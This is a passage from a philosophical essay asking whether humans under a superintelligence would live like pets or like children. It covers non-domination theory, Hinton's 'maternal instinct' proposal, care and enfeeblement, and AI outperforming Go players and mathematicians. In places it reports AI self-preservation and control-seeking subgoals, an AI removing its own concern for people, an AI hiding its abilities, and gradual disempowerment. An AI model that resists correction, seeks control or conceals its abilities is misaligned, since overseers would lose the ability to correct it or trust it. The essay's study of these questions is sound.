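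However, an AI that can't break its rules is still following rules that someone wrote. If engineers wrote them in 2035 and nobody could change them afterwards, people born in 2090 would live under the engineers' decisions with no way to object. The political theorist Gwilym David Blunt imagines a similar case, in which a legislator sets up a regime that favours one group over another, programs automatons to enforce it, and dies. The automatons are too simple to count as agents, nobody can reprogram them, and the favoured group can't control them. Blunt concludes that the system itself dominates people.

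Many republicans disagree, because they think only agents can dominate. Frank Lovett, another political theorist, imagines a society whose law permits slavery but which has no slaves yet. He thinks the law by itself dominates nobody, and that domination begins when masters bring in slaves and ends when they free them. On this view, if a superintelligence were only a complicated mechanism and not an agent, living under it would be like living beneath a volcano, which is dangerous but doesn't make anyone unfree in Pettit's sense.

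This reply probably fails for the kind of AI the argument is about. Republicans accept that a group such as a company can act as an agent, even though a company has no feelings of its own. A superintelligence that pursued aims and revised its plans would seem to be at least as much of an agent as a company. Saying that only a moral agent, one that understands right and wrong, can dominate doesn't help, because a master too deranged to understand right and wrong would still dominate his slaves. And if the AI were only a tool, whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else.

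Lovett's own theory is more favorable to fixed rules. He thinks power stops dominating people once reliably enforced and widely known rules constrain it, even if those people had no say in the rules. On this view, an AI that published its rules and always kept them would dominate nobody. But Lovett accepts that apartheid might have ceased to dominate if officials had followed its rules strictly, although it would still have been oppressive. So if he is right, people could escape domination and still live much as pets do. A dog's life would be more predictable if its owner kept to a strict public code about meals and walks, but the dog would have no more say in how it lived.

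### An AI that answers to human institutions

People might be freer under an AI whose rules they could change. Democracies already let central bankers set interest rates, a subject they know far more about than most legislators do. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence with limited authority could be accountable as central bankers are.

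Legislators can compare inflation with the bank's target, question the governor, replace her and change the bank's mandate. If she evades their questions, they can still replace her. But all these checks require them to judge the bank's performance for themselves. Suppose only the AI understood why prices had risen, or whether the target was still worth pursuing. The legislators would have to rely on the AI to assess its own performance, and Rost argues that all the checks would then fail together. Their legal power to override the AI could be as ineffective as the city council's veto.

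Republicans normally respond to domination by reforming institutions. Rost thinks this wouldn't work against an AI whose power came from the gap in ability. The gap could also tempt legislatures to hand over one subject after another to the AI, each time by a proper vote, which would be a form of the gradual disempowerment described earlier. He points out that Pettit developed his theory for people with roughly comparable minds, and thinks new theory may be needed to explain what it would mean to contest a far greater mind's decisions.

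Rost acknowledges that applying standards designed for human government to something beyond human understanding may look like a rigged test. He answers that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions, so they don't fail everything. That is a fair defence, but the standards could work well for central banks and still be wrong for a superintelligence.

He may also underrate the power to refuse. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning can still say no and go home, and this gives her much of the control she cares about. People might keep a similar veto over what happens to their bodies, homes and families, even if they understand little of the AI's advice. But they would need a way to enforce it. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes republican freedom in terms of "antipower", a reciprocal power over the people or institutions that govern you, and people would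 not have that power if their veto lasted only as long as the AI chose to respect it.

Other AI systems could perhaps enforce the veto. In Banks's Culture novel *Excession*, a Mind reads people's thoughts without their consent, and the other Minds give it an obscene nickname. Their disapproval may offer people some protection, but no human can hold a Mind to account. Similarly, a dog is safer if an inspector can fine its owner, but the dog has no power over either of them.

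### Is it enough that nobody interferes?

Some critics think Pettit's theory implies that domination is almost everywhere. A strong neighbour could knock you down, and a nurse could push her patient down the stairs. If the ability to interfere were enough for domination, even the gentlest nurse would dominate her patients. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman therefore proposes that only actual or attempted interference counts as domination.

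Pettit's defenders can reply that domination depends on whether someone could interfere without punishment. The neighbour would probably go to prison for hitting you, so he doesn't dominate you. The same is true of the nurse, as long as the hospital and the courts do their jobs. But the reply doesn't show that people living under a superintelligence would be free from domination, because nobody could punish the superintelligence.

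Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter argue that a theory of freedom as non-interference can already explain what is wrong with having a master. A slave who is allowed to run a shop can do that or insult his master, but probably not both, because the master might take the shop away after the insult. He therefore has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free man, and the more likely the master is to react, the less freedom the slave has. On this view, a superintelligence that people could safely insult would take away very little of their freedom.

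*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's answer to Kramer and Carter leaves him with a dilemma. He could resolve it by conceding that domination doesn't limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their best interests. Someone who was glad to live under a superintelligence might then lose no freedom. In his 2024 account, however, Pettit assumes that a hindrance reduces a person's freedom even when they welcome it.

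It is hard to settle this disagreement with examples. If people had an aunt who could legally cancel any of their decisions, many would want her to give up that power, even if they trusted her promise never to use it. But they have all known people who broke promises, and that experience may explain their unease better than any objection to unused power. An AI whose kindness was certain would be unlike anything anyone has experienced.

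Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether this would be so bad. He argues that Sparrow's reasoning implies we should also hope that God doesn't exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in our choices and we couldn't overthrow him. Some atheists would accept that conclusion, but Luck prefers to reject the premise that people should want to be completely free.

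To support this, Luck imagines that humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its life of luxury. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, so humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. He says the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while the right kind of agent can still stop us for the right reasons.

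Most people would agree that something should stop the attack, but republicans already allow interference to prevent harm to others, through laws that citizens control. The example doesn't show that an AI should be able to overrule a man about his own diet or marriage. Luck also says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

### What is objectionable about a pet's position

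Pets have grounds for complaint besides domination. Suppose a couple buy a spaniel. Because they own her, they can sell her or give her away. Breeders chose her parents for their coats and temperaments. A fence keeps her in the garden, and her owners decide what she eats and, often, when she dies.

A superintelligence could easily avoid owning people, since it would have no obvious use for legal title to them, and human law could continue to forbid slavery. Not being owned would have some value, but less than it seems if the AI could still do everything to people that an owner can.

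Selective breeding is a more realistic worry. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post, imagines an AI that encourages people with preferred traits to have children together, then introduces genetic changes to prevent disease, and eventually controls all human reproduction. The post says that dogs are generally happier than wolves in captivity, though dogs had no choice in the matter. Helping parents who asked for a child without an inherited disease would have little in common with dog breeding, but making children docile because docile people were easier to look after would be much closer to it. The children's contentment would then be poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

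Humans could be confined as pets are even if they had a whole planet to live on, or several, because the size of the space matters less than whether they can leave. Lovett treats how hard it is to leave as part of what makes a relationship dominating, since a worker who can easily find another job has little to fear from her boss. If the AI's power extended everywhere, a person who disliked living under it couldn't get away by moving to Mars.

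Only one of the spaniel's complaints, that others make the decisions, follows directly from the control step. A superintelligence could run everything without owning, breeding or confining anyone. But if it did run everything, people would have no way to stop it from doing those things.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose that we treat domestic animals as fellow citizens. A dog can't vote, but people who know her well can learn what she wants, and a society could take her interests into account in decisions about things such as public parks or veterinary care. Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on how people with severe intellectual disabilities can exercise citizenship with help from others who understand their wishes. A carer makes many decisions for such a person, but that doesn't make her the carer's pet.

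If a superintelligence treated humans as citizens, they would be much better placed than the dog, because they could vote, complain and explain themselves in words. The proposal is a good answer to anyone who thinks that depending on a more capable agent is degrading in itself. It is a less complete answer to Sparrow, because the dog would be a citizen only as long as humans respected her citizenship, so humans would still dominate her in Pettit's sense.

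### The case for being a pet

Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, as saying that we want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". There is a serious case for this view, even though the remark sounds flippant.

Sparrow contrasts the position of pets with that of equal citizens in a republic, but many people have never been equal citizens. A maid whose employer keeps her passport and whose husband takes her wages already has two unkind masters. A benevolent superintelligence could protect her from both. Domination comes in degrees on Pettit's theory, so she might be less dominated overall under this one distant power than she is now. But she might one day escape from her employer and her husband, whereas she could never escape from the superintelligence, and it could interfere in any choice she made. She might well accept its protection anyway, which would be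 understandable.

A defender of being a pet can also say that a happy pet is better off than a dead human. But Sparrow is asking what people should do while they still have other options, including not building the machine.

Sparrow's view is hardest to defend when the care is perfect and certain to continue. The person's plans succeed, she is never afraid, and the AI never overrules her. Sparrow can still say that she lacks the standing of an equal. Some people would give up much comfort for that standing, while others wouldn't notice its absence. A spaniel presumably doesn't mind being less than an equal because it has no concept of equality, but an adult human does have that concept, so the same position could be worse for her, even with better care.

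### Would an AI keep humans as they are?

Sparrow and Wozniak both imagine an AI that would want to keep humans. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even an AI that liked pets would keep humans as they are. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that horse numbers collapsed last century and that the remaining horses are there because people like them. They add that there would be even fewer if people could have had artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride.

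An AI that enjoyed human company might create companions that were more amusing and less trouble than humans. Or it might keep humans and gradually change them to suit its tastes, much as people bred wolves into dogs so different that someone who wants a pug wouldn't be satisfied with a wolf.

This objection is strong against an AI that likes certain human qualities, because something else could have more of them. It is weaker against an AI that cares about particular people. A woman who loves her old dog wouldn't swap him for a puppy that shed less. But she probably doesn't care whether dogs like him still exist in a thousand years. An AI with her kind of love might likewise look after everyone now alive and still let the species change.

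*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that much weaker concern could be enough to save humanity. If people discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, they probably wouldn't want it to die out, as long as protecting it was completely safe and took almost no resources. AI systems that had learned from human writing might have a similar attitude towards us. For that attitude to last, they would also have to keep their values and their successors' values from drifting.

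The octopuses in this example wouldn't really be pets, however. Nobody would breed them or choose their food, and they could run their own affairs on the sea floor. They would be more like wild animals, which Donaldson and Kymlicka think should have sovereignty over their territory. But they would still be at the mercy of anyone who could drain the bay.

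## Would it be better to be cared for as children are?

A four-year-old has even less freedom than a pet dog in some respects. Her parents decide where she lives, what she eats and when she goes to bed, as a dog's owners do, and they also make her learn to read. Yet few adults feel humiliated when they remember being four, and most people would probably rather be told that they would be a superintelligence's children than its pets.

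### How a child differs from a pet

Parents want their children to become independent. A mother teaches her daughter to look both ways at the kerb so that she can one day cross the road alone, while an owner teaches a spaniel to sit at the kerb so that it will always wait for a command.

Parents also have to consider the wishes of the adult their child will become. Making a boy brush his teeth when he refuses is paternalism, which means overriding or steering someone's choices for that person's own good, but at thirty he will probably be glad his parents did it. A dog will never look back on its trips to the vet in this way. The boy's dependence also ends at eighteen, when he can leave home and make his own choices.

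If humans never caught up with a superintelligence, even through enhancement, the comparison with children would be much less comforting, because a lifetime in its care would be more like a pet's life than a child's. A guardian can't aim to make people independent if it knows they never will be. Nor would anyone become wise enough to look back and judge its decisions, as adults judge their parents' decisions.

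But children don't have to match their parents' abilities to become adults. An investor's daughter may always be worse with money than her mother, and she still takes charge of her own savings at eighteen. We ask whether she can run an ordinary life, even if someone else could run it better. Most adults can, and the existence of a superintelligence wouldn't make them any worse at it, so the gap in ability doesn't by itself make them like children.

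A defender of the argument could answer that people's ability to manage their own affairs depends on their surroundings. A shepherd who has managed his for forty years might lose his flock in an afternoon if he had to bargain with machines that could predict which words would persuade him. He would then need a guardian, even though he was as shrewd as ever. Whether adults could go on living as adults would therefore depend on the world the superintelligence made for them and on whether it let them make their own decisions.

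### Hinton's mothers

Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that technology companies should give AI "maternal instincts", so that superintelligence would treat people as a mother treats her baby. This reverses the familiar image of AI as humanity's child. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects capable AI agents to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he doesn't think people can rely on dominating them. He knows of only one model for a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby".

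Hinton offers this mainly as a way to survive. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, and a person with that belief can recommend being a baby without finding it attractive. He has also said that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in a TechCentral.ie column, 2026). Unlike grown children, however, humans in an AI's care might have nowhere else to go.

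A baby also may not control much. She can get her mother out of bed at three in the morning, but she has no say in whether the family moves to another country, and she can't ask for a vaccine. Hinton does want more for people than feeding and comfort. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, a slide at his 2026 talk in Toronto said that AI should want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". A good parent wants the same for a child, but "rather limited" suggests that humans would never catch up with AI.

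The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who runs the company World Labs, disagreed at another session of the Las Vegas conference. According to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity*, she said, "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," and called for "human-centered AI" instead. Her phrase suggests a technology that serves people's purposes, so people would not be in the position of infants. This is easier to imagine with today's systems than with a machine that could outwit everyone who tried to direct it.

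Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Many women don't bond with their babies immediately, and research suggests they often learn the attachment over time. This counts against Hinton's name for his proposal more than the proposal itself, since something mothers learn might be easier to teach to a machine. But Hinton said that mothers also act under social pressure. Neighbours can shame a mother who neglects her baby, and a court can take the baby away. Nobody could do either to a superintelligence, so its concern for people would have to last without such pressure.

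Hinton admitted in Las Vegas that the technical details were unclear. He has since said that the task is closer to raising a child than to engineering, and that developers should be more careful about what they train AI on. El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* quotes him asking whether you would teach your child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

A superintelligence might also be able to rewrite its own code and remove its concern for people. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Hinton, speaking in Tenerife in October 2026, argued that designers should make it not want to. A mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This reasoning is sound up to a point, since anyone who cares about something has a reason to go on caring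 about it. But Sparrow's worry about making an AI's mistakes permanent applies too, since a mother who wanted her son to stay a baby for ever would have the same reason to keep that wish. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* also points out that researchers have no reliable method for giving a superintelligence a lasting concern for people.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tests a small part of the idea and argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In a simulated world, a few people get thirsty and ask for water. A network can bring it to them or carry on with a task that earns it a reward, much as a child might keep playing a video game. During training, a second network blocks its harmful choices and teaches it to judge which actions are acceptable. After the second network is removed, those judgments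 act as a veto. The network first rules out harmful actions and then uses the reward to choose among the rest, so no reward can make it ignore a thirsty person it could have helped. A fixed penalty for harm would be less safe, because a big enough reward could outweigh it. In an experiment that also tested what the networks said to people, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

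The water world has only 27 combinations of circumstances and actions for the network to judge, and Balogh fixed the definition of harm in advance. He also protected the veto from tampering. He has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep the veto, which is what Hinton needs a superintelligence to do. Balogh's definition of harm covers leaving people thirsty and giving them poisoned water, but it doesn't count it as harm if they never learn to fetch water for themselves.

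### Spoiling people

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) explains the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that good care supports the other person's developing agency and doesn't aim at a predetermined result. A father who arranges his daughter's whole childhood to make her a doctor may succeed and still have cared for her badly.

Some of the earliest science fiction about life with machines portrayed them as caregivers, and the writer Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, expects this to become reality. According to Rousse, Christian sees AI training moving towards a caring relationship as hand-written behaviour gives way to learning from people's demonstrations and preferences. People bring up the AI at first, and it would look after them once it became more capable than they are. Christian adds that carers often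 act against what someone wants at the moment for that person's own good.

For adults, much depends on who decides what is good for them. Suppose a woman asks an AI to lock her phone at ten every night, and at eleven she begs for it back. If the AI refuses, it frustrates that wish but serves another, her wish not to want the phone at eleven. If the AI instead locks her phone without asking her, because it has concluded that she would be better off, it treats her as a child. A father who makes his child brush her teeth can justify it by her later gratitude, but the AI can't, because a superintelligence could presumably make the woman grateful for almost anything.

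Stuart Russell worries that too much help from machines would lead to what he calls enfeeblement. As machines took over the work, people would gradually lose the knowledge and skill to maintain their own civilisation, until they were "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thinks the remedy has to be partly cultural, with people learning to value autonomy and ability. Christian thinks a bad carer might cause enfeeblement by spoiling us.

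Rousse thinks Russell has misidentified the greatest loss. He is more afraid that nothing on board would matter to the passengers than that they might forget how to navigate. He defines care as a set of skills, not a feeling of affection, and describes four that people could lose without practice. To see how they work together, suppose a man walking home along a river notices foam on the water.

The man notices the foam through what Rousse calls receptivity, the capacity to find something important before calculating whether it is useful. Rousse thinks dating apps and online shops weaken this capacity by arranging the options in advance. An AI that planned the man's walks around his known tastes might never take him past the foam, but he could come across it if the AI left some of the route to chance.

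The man feels that something is wrong but can't yet say what. Articulation is the skill of turning that feeling into words other people can act on. Rousse's example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise a pervasive kind of mistreatment at work and organise against it. If an AI wrote the man's letter to the council, he might never work out what he objected to. The AI could instead ask him questions until he could write the letter himself.

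A man who starts a campaign to clean up a river could spend six years on it and fail. He has to commit without knowing whether it will work, and an AI that always recommended the safest use of his evenings would teach him not to take such risks. A more helpful AI would show him what he might have to give up and let him choose. If he was losing heart in the third year, it could help him decide whether to go on.

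He also needs neighbours to take turns testing the water. Rousse's fourth skill, conscientious coordination, is making requests and promises, and putting things right when somebody breaks a promise. If AI agents drew up the rota and silently filled every gap, nobody would have to ask a favour or apologise for missing a turn. An agent could instead tell him about the gap and let him ring the neighbour.

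Rousse doesn't measure whether AI has these effects, and the help he distrusts is sometimes what people need. A woman who has just learned the language may want the AI to write her letter to the council, which won't read it otherwise. He also acknowledges that caring isn't always good, since drug cartels care about their business too. Even so, he identifies a danger that comfortable people wouldn't notice, because once they had stopped caring, the loss wouldn't trouble them.

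But better design would help the man only while the river had foam on it. Rousse says that if you care about something, there is always more to do for it, but a superintelligence that cleaned every river overnight would keep leaving people less to do. It might have to hold back so that people still had chances to care for things.

### Better rules and no meddling

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* describes two dangers of powerful help. It may break the connection between what people choose and what they get, or people may trust it so completely that they stop making an effort, like some heirs to large trust funds.

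To illustrate the first danger, he imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. Although the gift is small, your work makes no difference to your final total, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. If the AI instead gives you $1,000,000 whatever it predicts, and you still work, you finish with $1,999,750. This gift is four thousand times bigger, but it leaves you more in control because every dollar you earn adds to your total.

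Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could improve the background rules of the world and otherwise leave people's lives alone. The rules would have to be stable and understandable enough for people to plan around, as engineers plan around gravity. Gravity doesn't change to suit anyone's needs, so people don't plead with it for help. In *31 Laws of Fun* he adds that the rules should be the same for everyone. The shepherd could probably manage in such a world if its rules stopped machines from tailoring their words to his weaknesses.

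One reader of the essay objected that the rules we would want might be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence. Gravity acts on toddlers as it does on everything else, so something would have to watch the stairs to ensure that no toddler ever got hurt falling down them. Simple rules could still help a lot, for example by giving everyone stronger bones. But the superintelligence would have chosen the rules, and unless people could change them, they would remain in its power in Sparrow's sense.

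The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts the inequality more openly. He spoke about flourishing in a highly unequal world at a workshop on 14 July 2025. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* outlines his argument. He expects future beings to differ greatly in power and intelligence, and he thinks we should aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like the one between parent and child. An audience member asked how to get love and care started. According to Schaeffer's (2025) notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Ngo replied that an earlier version of his vision had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable counted. He said that combining such inequality with modern egalitarianism was new and that much work remained.

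*What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a LessWrong post, describes what a healthy relationship might involve. The superintelligence would respect values different from its own and let people pursue projects that seemed silly. It would also give them room to fail, "as long as they don't hurt themselves". That exception could be very large, because many human failures hurt somebody. David Duvenaud, who helped organise a post-AGI workshop, was not reassured by the proposals made there. He thinks nobody has yet described an especially plausible path on which AI would respect human interests, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

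### A cure tomorrow or in ten years

Suppose a disease kills 40,000 people a year, and a superintelligence could cure it tomorrow, while 4,000 human researchers would need ten years. If the superintelligence held back so that the researchers could find the cure themselves, 400,000 people would die in the meantime, or a hundred for each researcher. Others would survive but spend years ill.

When a father lets his son tie his own shoelaces, the family is late for school, but the boy learns how to do it. The delay does little harm, and the boy gets most of the benefit. Patients made to wait for a human cure would suffer far more, and for somebody else's benefit. This would be worse than paternalism, which is at least meant to benefit the person it overrides. Some adults might volunteer to wait, but a sick two-year-old couldn't.

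Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require the delay. He writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. A cure could also count as one of his improved rules, since people can still plan their lives in a world without cancer.

If the superintelligence did hold back, the patients would need the researchers, who could save about 110 lives by finishing a day early. By most of the standards philosophers apply to achievement, this would be difficult and valuable work. But it would be necessary only because the superintelligence withheld its help. If it would provide the cure on request, the researchers would have to ask for it, as the biochemist would. If it wouldn't, they would be like a firefighter who learns that his colleagues let a house burn so that he could rescue the family. He did rescue them and deserves their gratitude, but he would probably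 wish he had never had the chance. The superintelligence could spare the researchers this feeling by hiding its abilities, but Yudkowsky rejects that kind of deception because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

A better reason to keep human researchers at work is Russell's point that people shouldn't forget how to look after themselves, in case the machines fail. No patient would have to wait for a cure, because the researchers could practise on diseases that the superintelligence had already cured, without looking up the answers, as pilots practise emergencies in a simulator.

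Holding back is much easier to defend when the people it harms have agreed to it and also benefit, as when a town designs its own park and puts the benches in the wrong place. But the pet argument is mostly about people losing their part in large matters, such as disease and famine. The more harm a problem does, the harder it is to justify leaving it for people to solve. The man and his neighbours can have their six years if the foam on the river only spoils the view, but not if it is poisoning children downstream.

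## What has happened to people whom machines outperformed or who no longer had to work?

Some people have already been through part of what the pet argument describes. Machines overtook the best chess players in the 1990s and the best Go players in 2016, and in 2026 they began to solve problems that mathematicians had spent their careers on. Other people have lost their jobs, retired, or won enough money to work less, and researchers have studied how they felt afterwards.

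### Go and chess players

Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world Go champion, lost to AlphaGo by four games to one. He retired in 2019, aged 36, according to an AFP report in the South China Morning Post. He said he would not be at the top even if he became number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (ITPro, *Go champion quits because of "unbeatable" AI*).

He has since given other reasons. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that losing to AI had meant "my entire world was collapsing" (quoted in The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*). He said people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but much of this had disappeared since AI appeared. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he gave up because he could no longer enjoy the game. In an interview with Google Korea, he compared learning Go from AI to looking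 at the answer sheet (reported in the same newspaper's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*).

Very few Go players could ever have become the best in the world, so few could lose what Lee lost in 2016. His complaint about the answer sheet applies to far more players. An amateur who spends an evening working out a reply to an opening can now learn in seconds that a program rates another move higher.

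Lee's retirement is only one case, and he had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association over the fees it took. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2017, kept competing. Shin Jin-seo, who later became the top-ranked player, studied with AI so closely that fans nicknamed him "Shintelligence".

Professional Go players, on the whole, made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI arrived. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. After superhuman AI arrived, players also more often made moves that nobody had played before, and these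 new moves became associated with better decisions.

Shin and colleagues rightly say only that AI "may have" caused the improvement, since they had no comparison group of professionals without AI. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at the years around the public release of Go programs. In 749,190 moves, they found fewer and smaller mistakes after the release, especially early in the game, and young players improved most. The players' moves also became more like the program's. Some moves that were new to human Go may therefore have come from the program, which would support Lee's complaint.

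Neither study measured whether the players still enjoyed Go. Lee could be right that the game has lost something, even if his former rivals now play better than anyone did before.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, reached 100 million members in December 2022. That figure includes abandoned accounts, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many newcomers. It still shows that a game can become very popular long after people have lost hope of beating machines at it. Go has become less popular in Japan, but it had been losing players there for decades before AlphaGo.

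Chess players have coped partly by keeping machines out of their contests. Websites ban people who use a program during a game, and spectators still watch humans play, even though their phones could correct the players' mistakes. This fits Suits's account of games, since a chess player never wanted to trap the king by the most efficient means available. Chess is an easy case for the same reason. Nobody outside the game needed the result, so the machines did not take over a service that players had provided to others.

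### What AI proved in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is a harder case, because mathematicians want the answers as well as the pleasure of looking for them. Many of AI's recent proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, for the case in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Scott Aaronson, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), wrote that an OpenAI model had apparently verified the answer in Lean, but that probably no human had yet read and understood the 166-page solution. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, only some of which had Lean proofs. It later withdrew three that had none, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*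 attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. They had used several checking programs, so the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Within a week Anthropic had cut the proof to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz's *AI #196*).

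Other claims from the same week have had less scrutiny. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, with Lean code, that VP and VNP are different, which is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Aaronson accepted both proofs the next day in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), but invited experts to report any real technical problem. OpenAI also claims to have found the exact theoretical limit on how fast anyone can multiply large matrices (grids of numbers). This result is the least secure because its Lean proof covers a narrower statement than the paper does. iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) also found no announcement of an independent review.

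Checking a proof in Lean doesn't give anyone an understanding of it. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and acknowledged that he did not yet fully grasp the mathematics (TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*). In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

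### What mathematicians say they work for

Aaronson had been writing about his own motivation since the summer. In an August post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he wrote that 2026 was clearly the last year of research "in the style we've known it". He had just spent several weeks teaching theoretical computer science to eleven- and twelve-year-olds at a maths camp, with pencils, whiteboards and protractors. The children knew that AI could do nearly all the puzzles better than any human. He thought the camp had value if anything did, because learning "is what nerdy humans are here to do". He asked whether he would want P versus NP solved if that destroyed mathematics as a practice to pass on to curious children, and left the question open.

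By September he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. If he did prove one, he wrote, it would be for enjoyment or edification. He is calm about this in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, where he points out that most people already find meaning in family, community, art and food, and suggests that the others "should just get over ourselves". But he also describes a feeling in the pit of his stomach when he puts his children to bed, because he can't think what they could learn now that would be relevant to their future.

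He is also afraid of a catastrophe, so his distress isn't straightforward evidence that people need to be needed. When his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, told him that water was leaking in their house, he replied that many of the smartest people he knows think the end of the known world may be 12 to 18 months away. She answered that they should still fix the leak.

Moshkovitz had lost more than he had. For as long as Aaronson had known her, she had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson reports that their nine-year-old son taunted her about the robot that had solved the problem of her whole career. He writes that she was probably feeling every emotion at once. She had the consolation that the conjecture was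 true, which many colleagues had doubted. That night she texted her husband that the paper was horribly written and relied on "some alien craziness". But she was still curious, and thought there might be a more natural proof and a lot to learn from the aliens.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth was delighted to find in March that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. "What a joy it is," he wrote in a note that Willison (2026) quotes, to learn that his conjecture had a nice solution. Henry Yuen, who had worked on another problem that AI solved, was gratified that the proof began where his own paper had left off (Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*).

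Kirwin Hampshire reacted very differently. In a post quoted in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, he describes "a profound spiritual crisis" and says that, for him, the feeling of learning mathematics depends on its connection to an act of discovery and creation. This is close to the sense of joint effort that Lederman fears losing. Knuth could more easily enjoy the answer because he had spent a few weeks on his problem at the end of a long and celebrated career. Someone who has built a life around making discoveries, or is only starting to, has more to lose.

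AI may even make things better for mathematicians who mainly want to understand. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls it "a fantastic tool" at this stage in his career. He has used it to understand ideas that interest him, and he sees such understanding as the point of mathematics. But it may be hard to gain that understanding without searching for the answer oneself. Alberto (2026), in *Millennium Pastimes*, summarises the view of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, that struggling with a problem changes the mathematician and that much of a proof's value is lost without the struggle. A student can refuse to look at the answer, as chess players refuse to use a program, but this would take more self-discipline than before, because until now an open problem had no known answer to look up.

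Some mathematicians say they work for pleasure. Pierre Deligne said he chose the career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing" (*Knowledge Collapse*, Boston Review, 2026). Nestor Guillen, of New York University, thinks people will keep solving problems just as they will keep dancing. Both remarks appear to support Danaher's case for a life of games, but Deligne was also talking about earning a living. The mathematician Hannah Fry asks how anyone could justify funding a university department if AI advanced knowledge faster and more cheaply (Guillen and Fry are both quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

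Losing the departments would also mean losing the training they provide. Daniel Litt told the *Washington Post* there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost" (article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A reader of Aaronson's August post complained that one of the AI-produced results would have been a good project for training a student. Dancing doesn't take ten years of specialised teaching, so it could survive without salaries much more easily than research mathematics.

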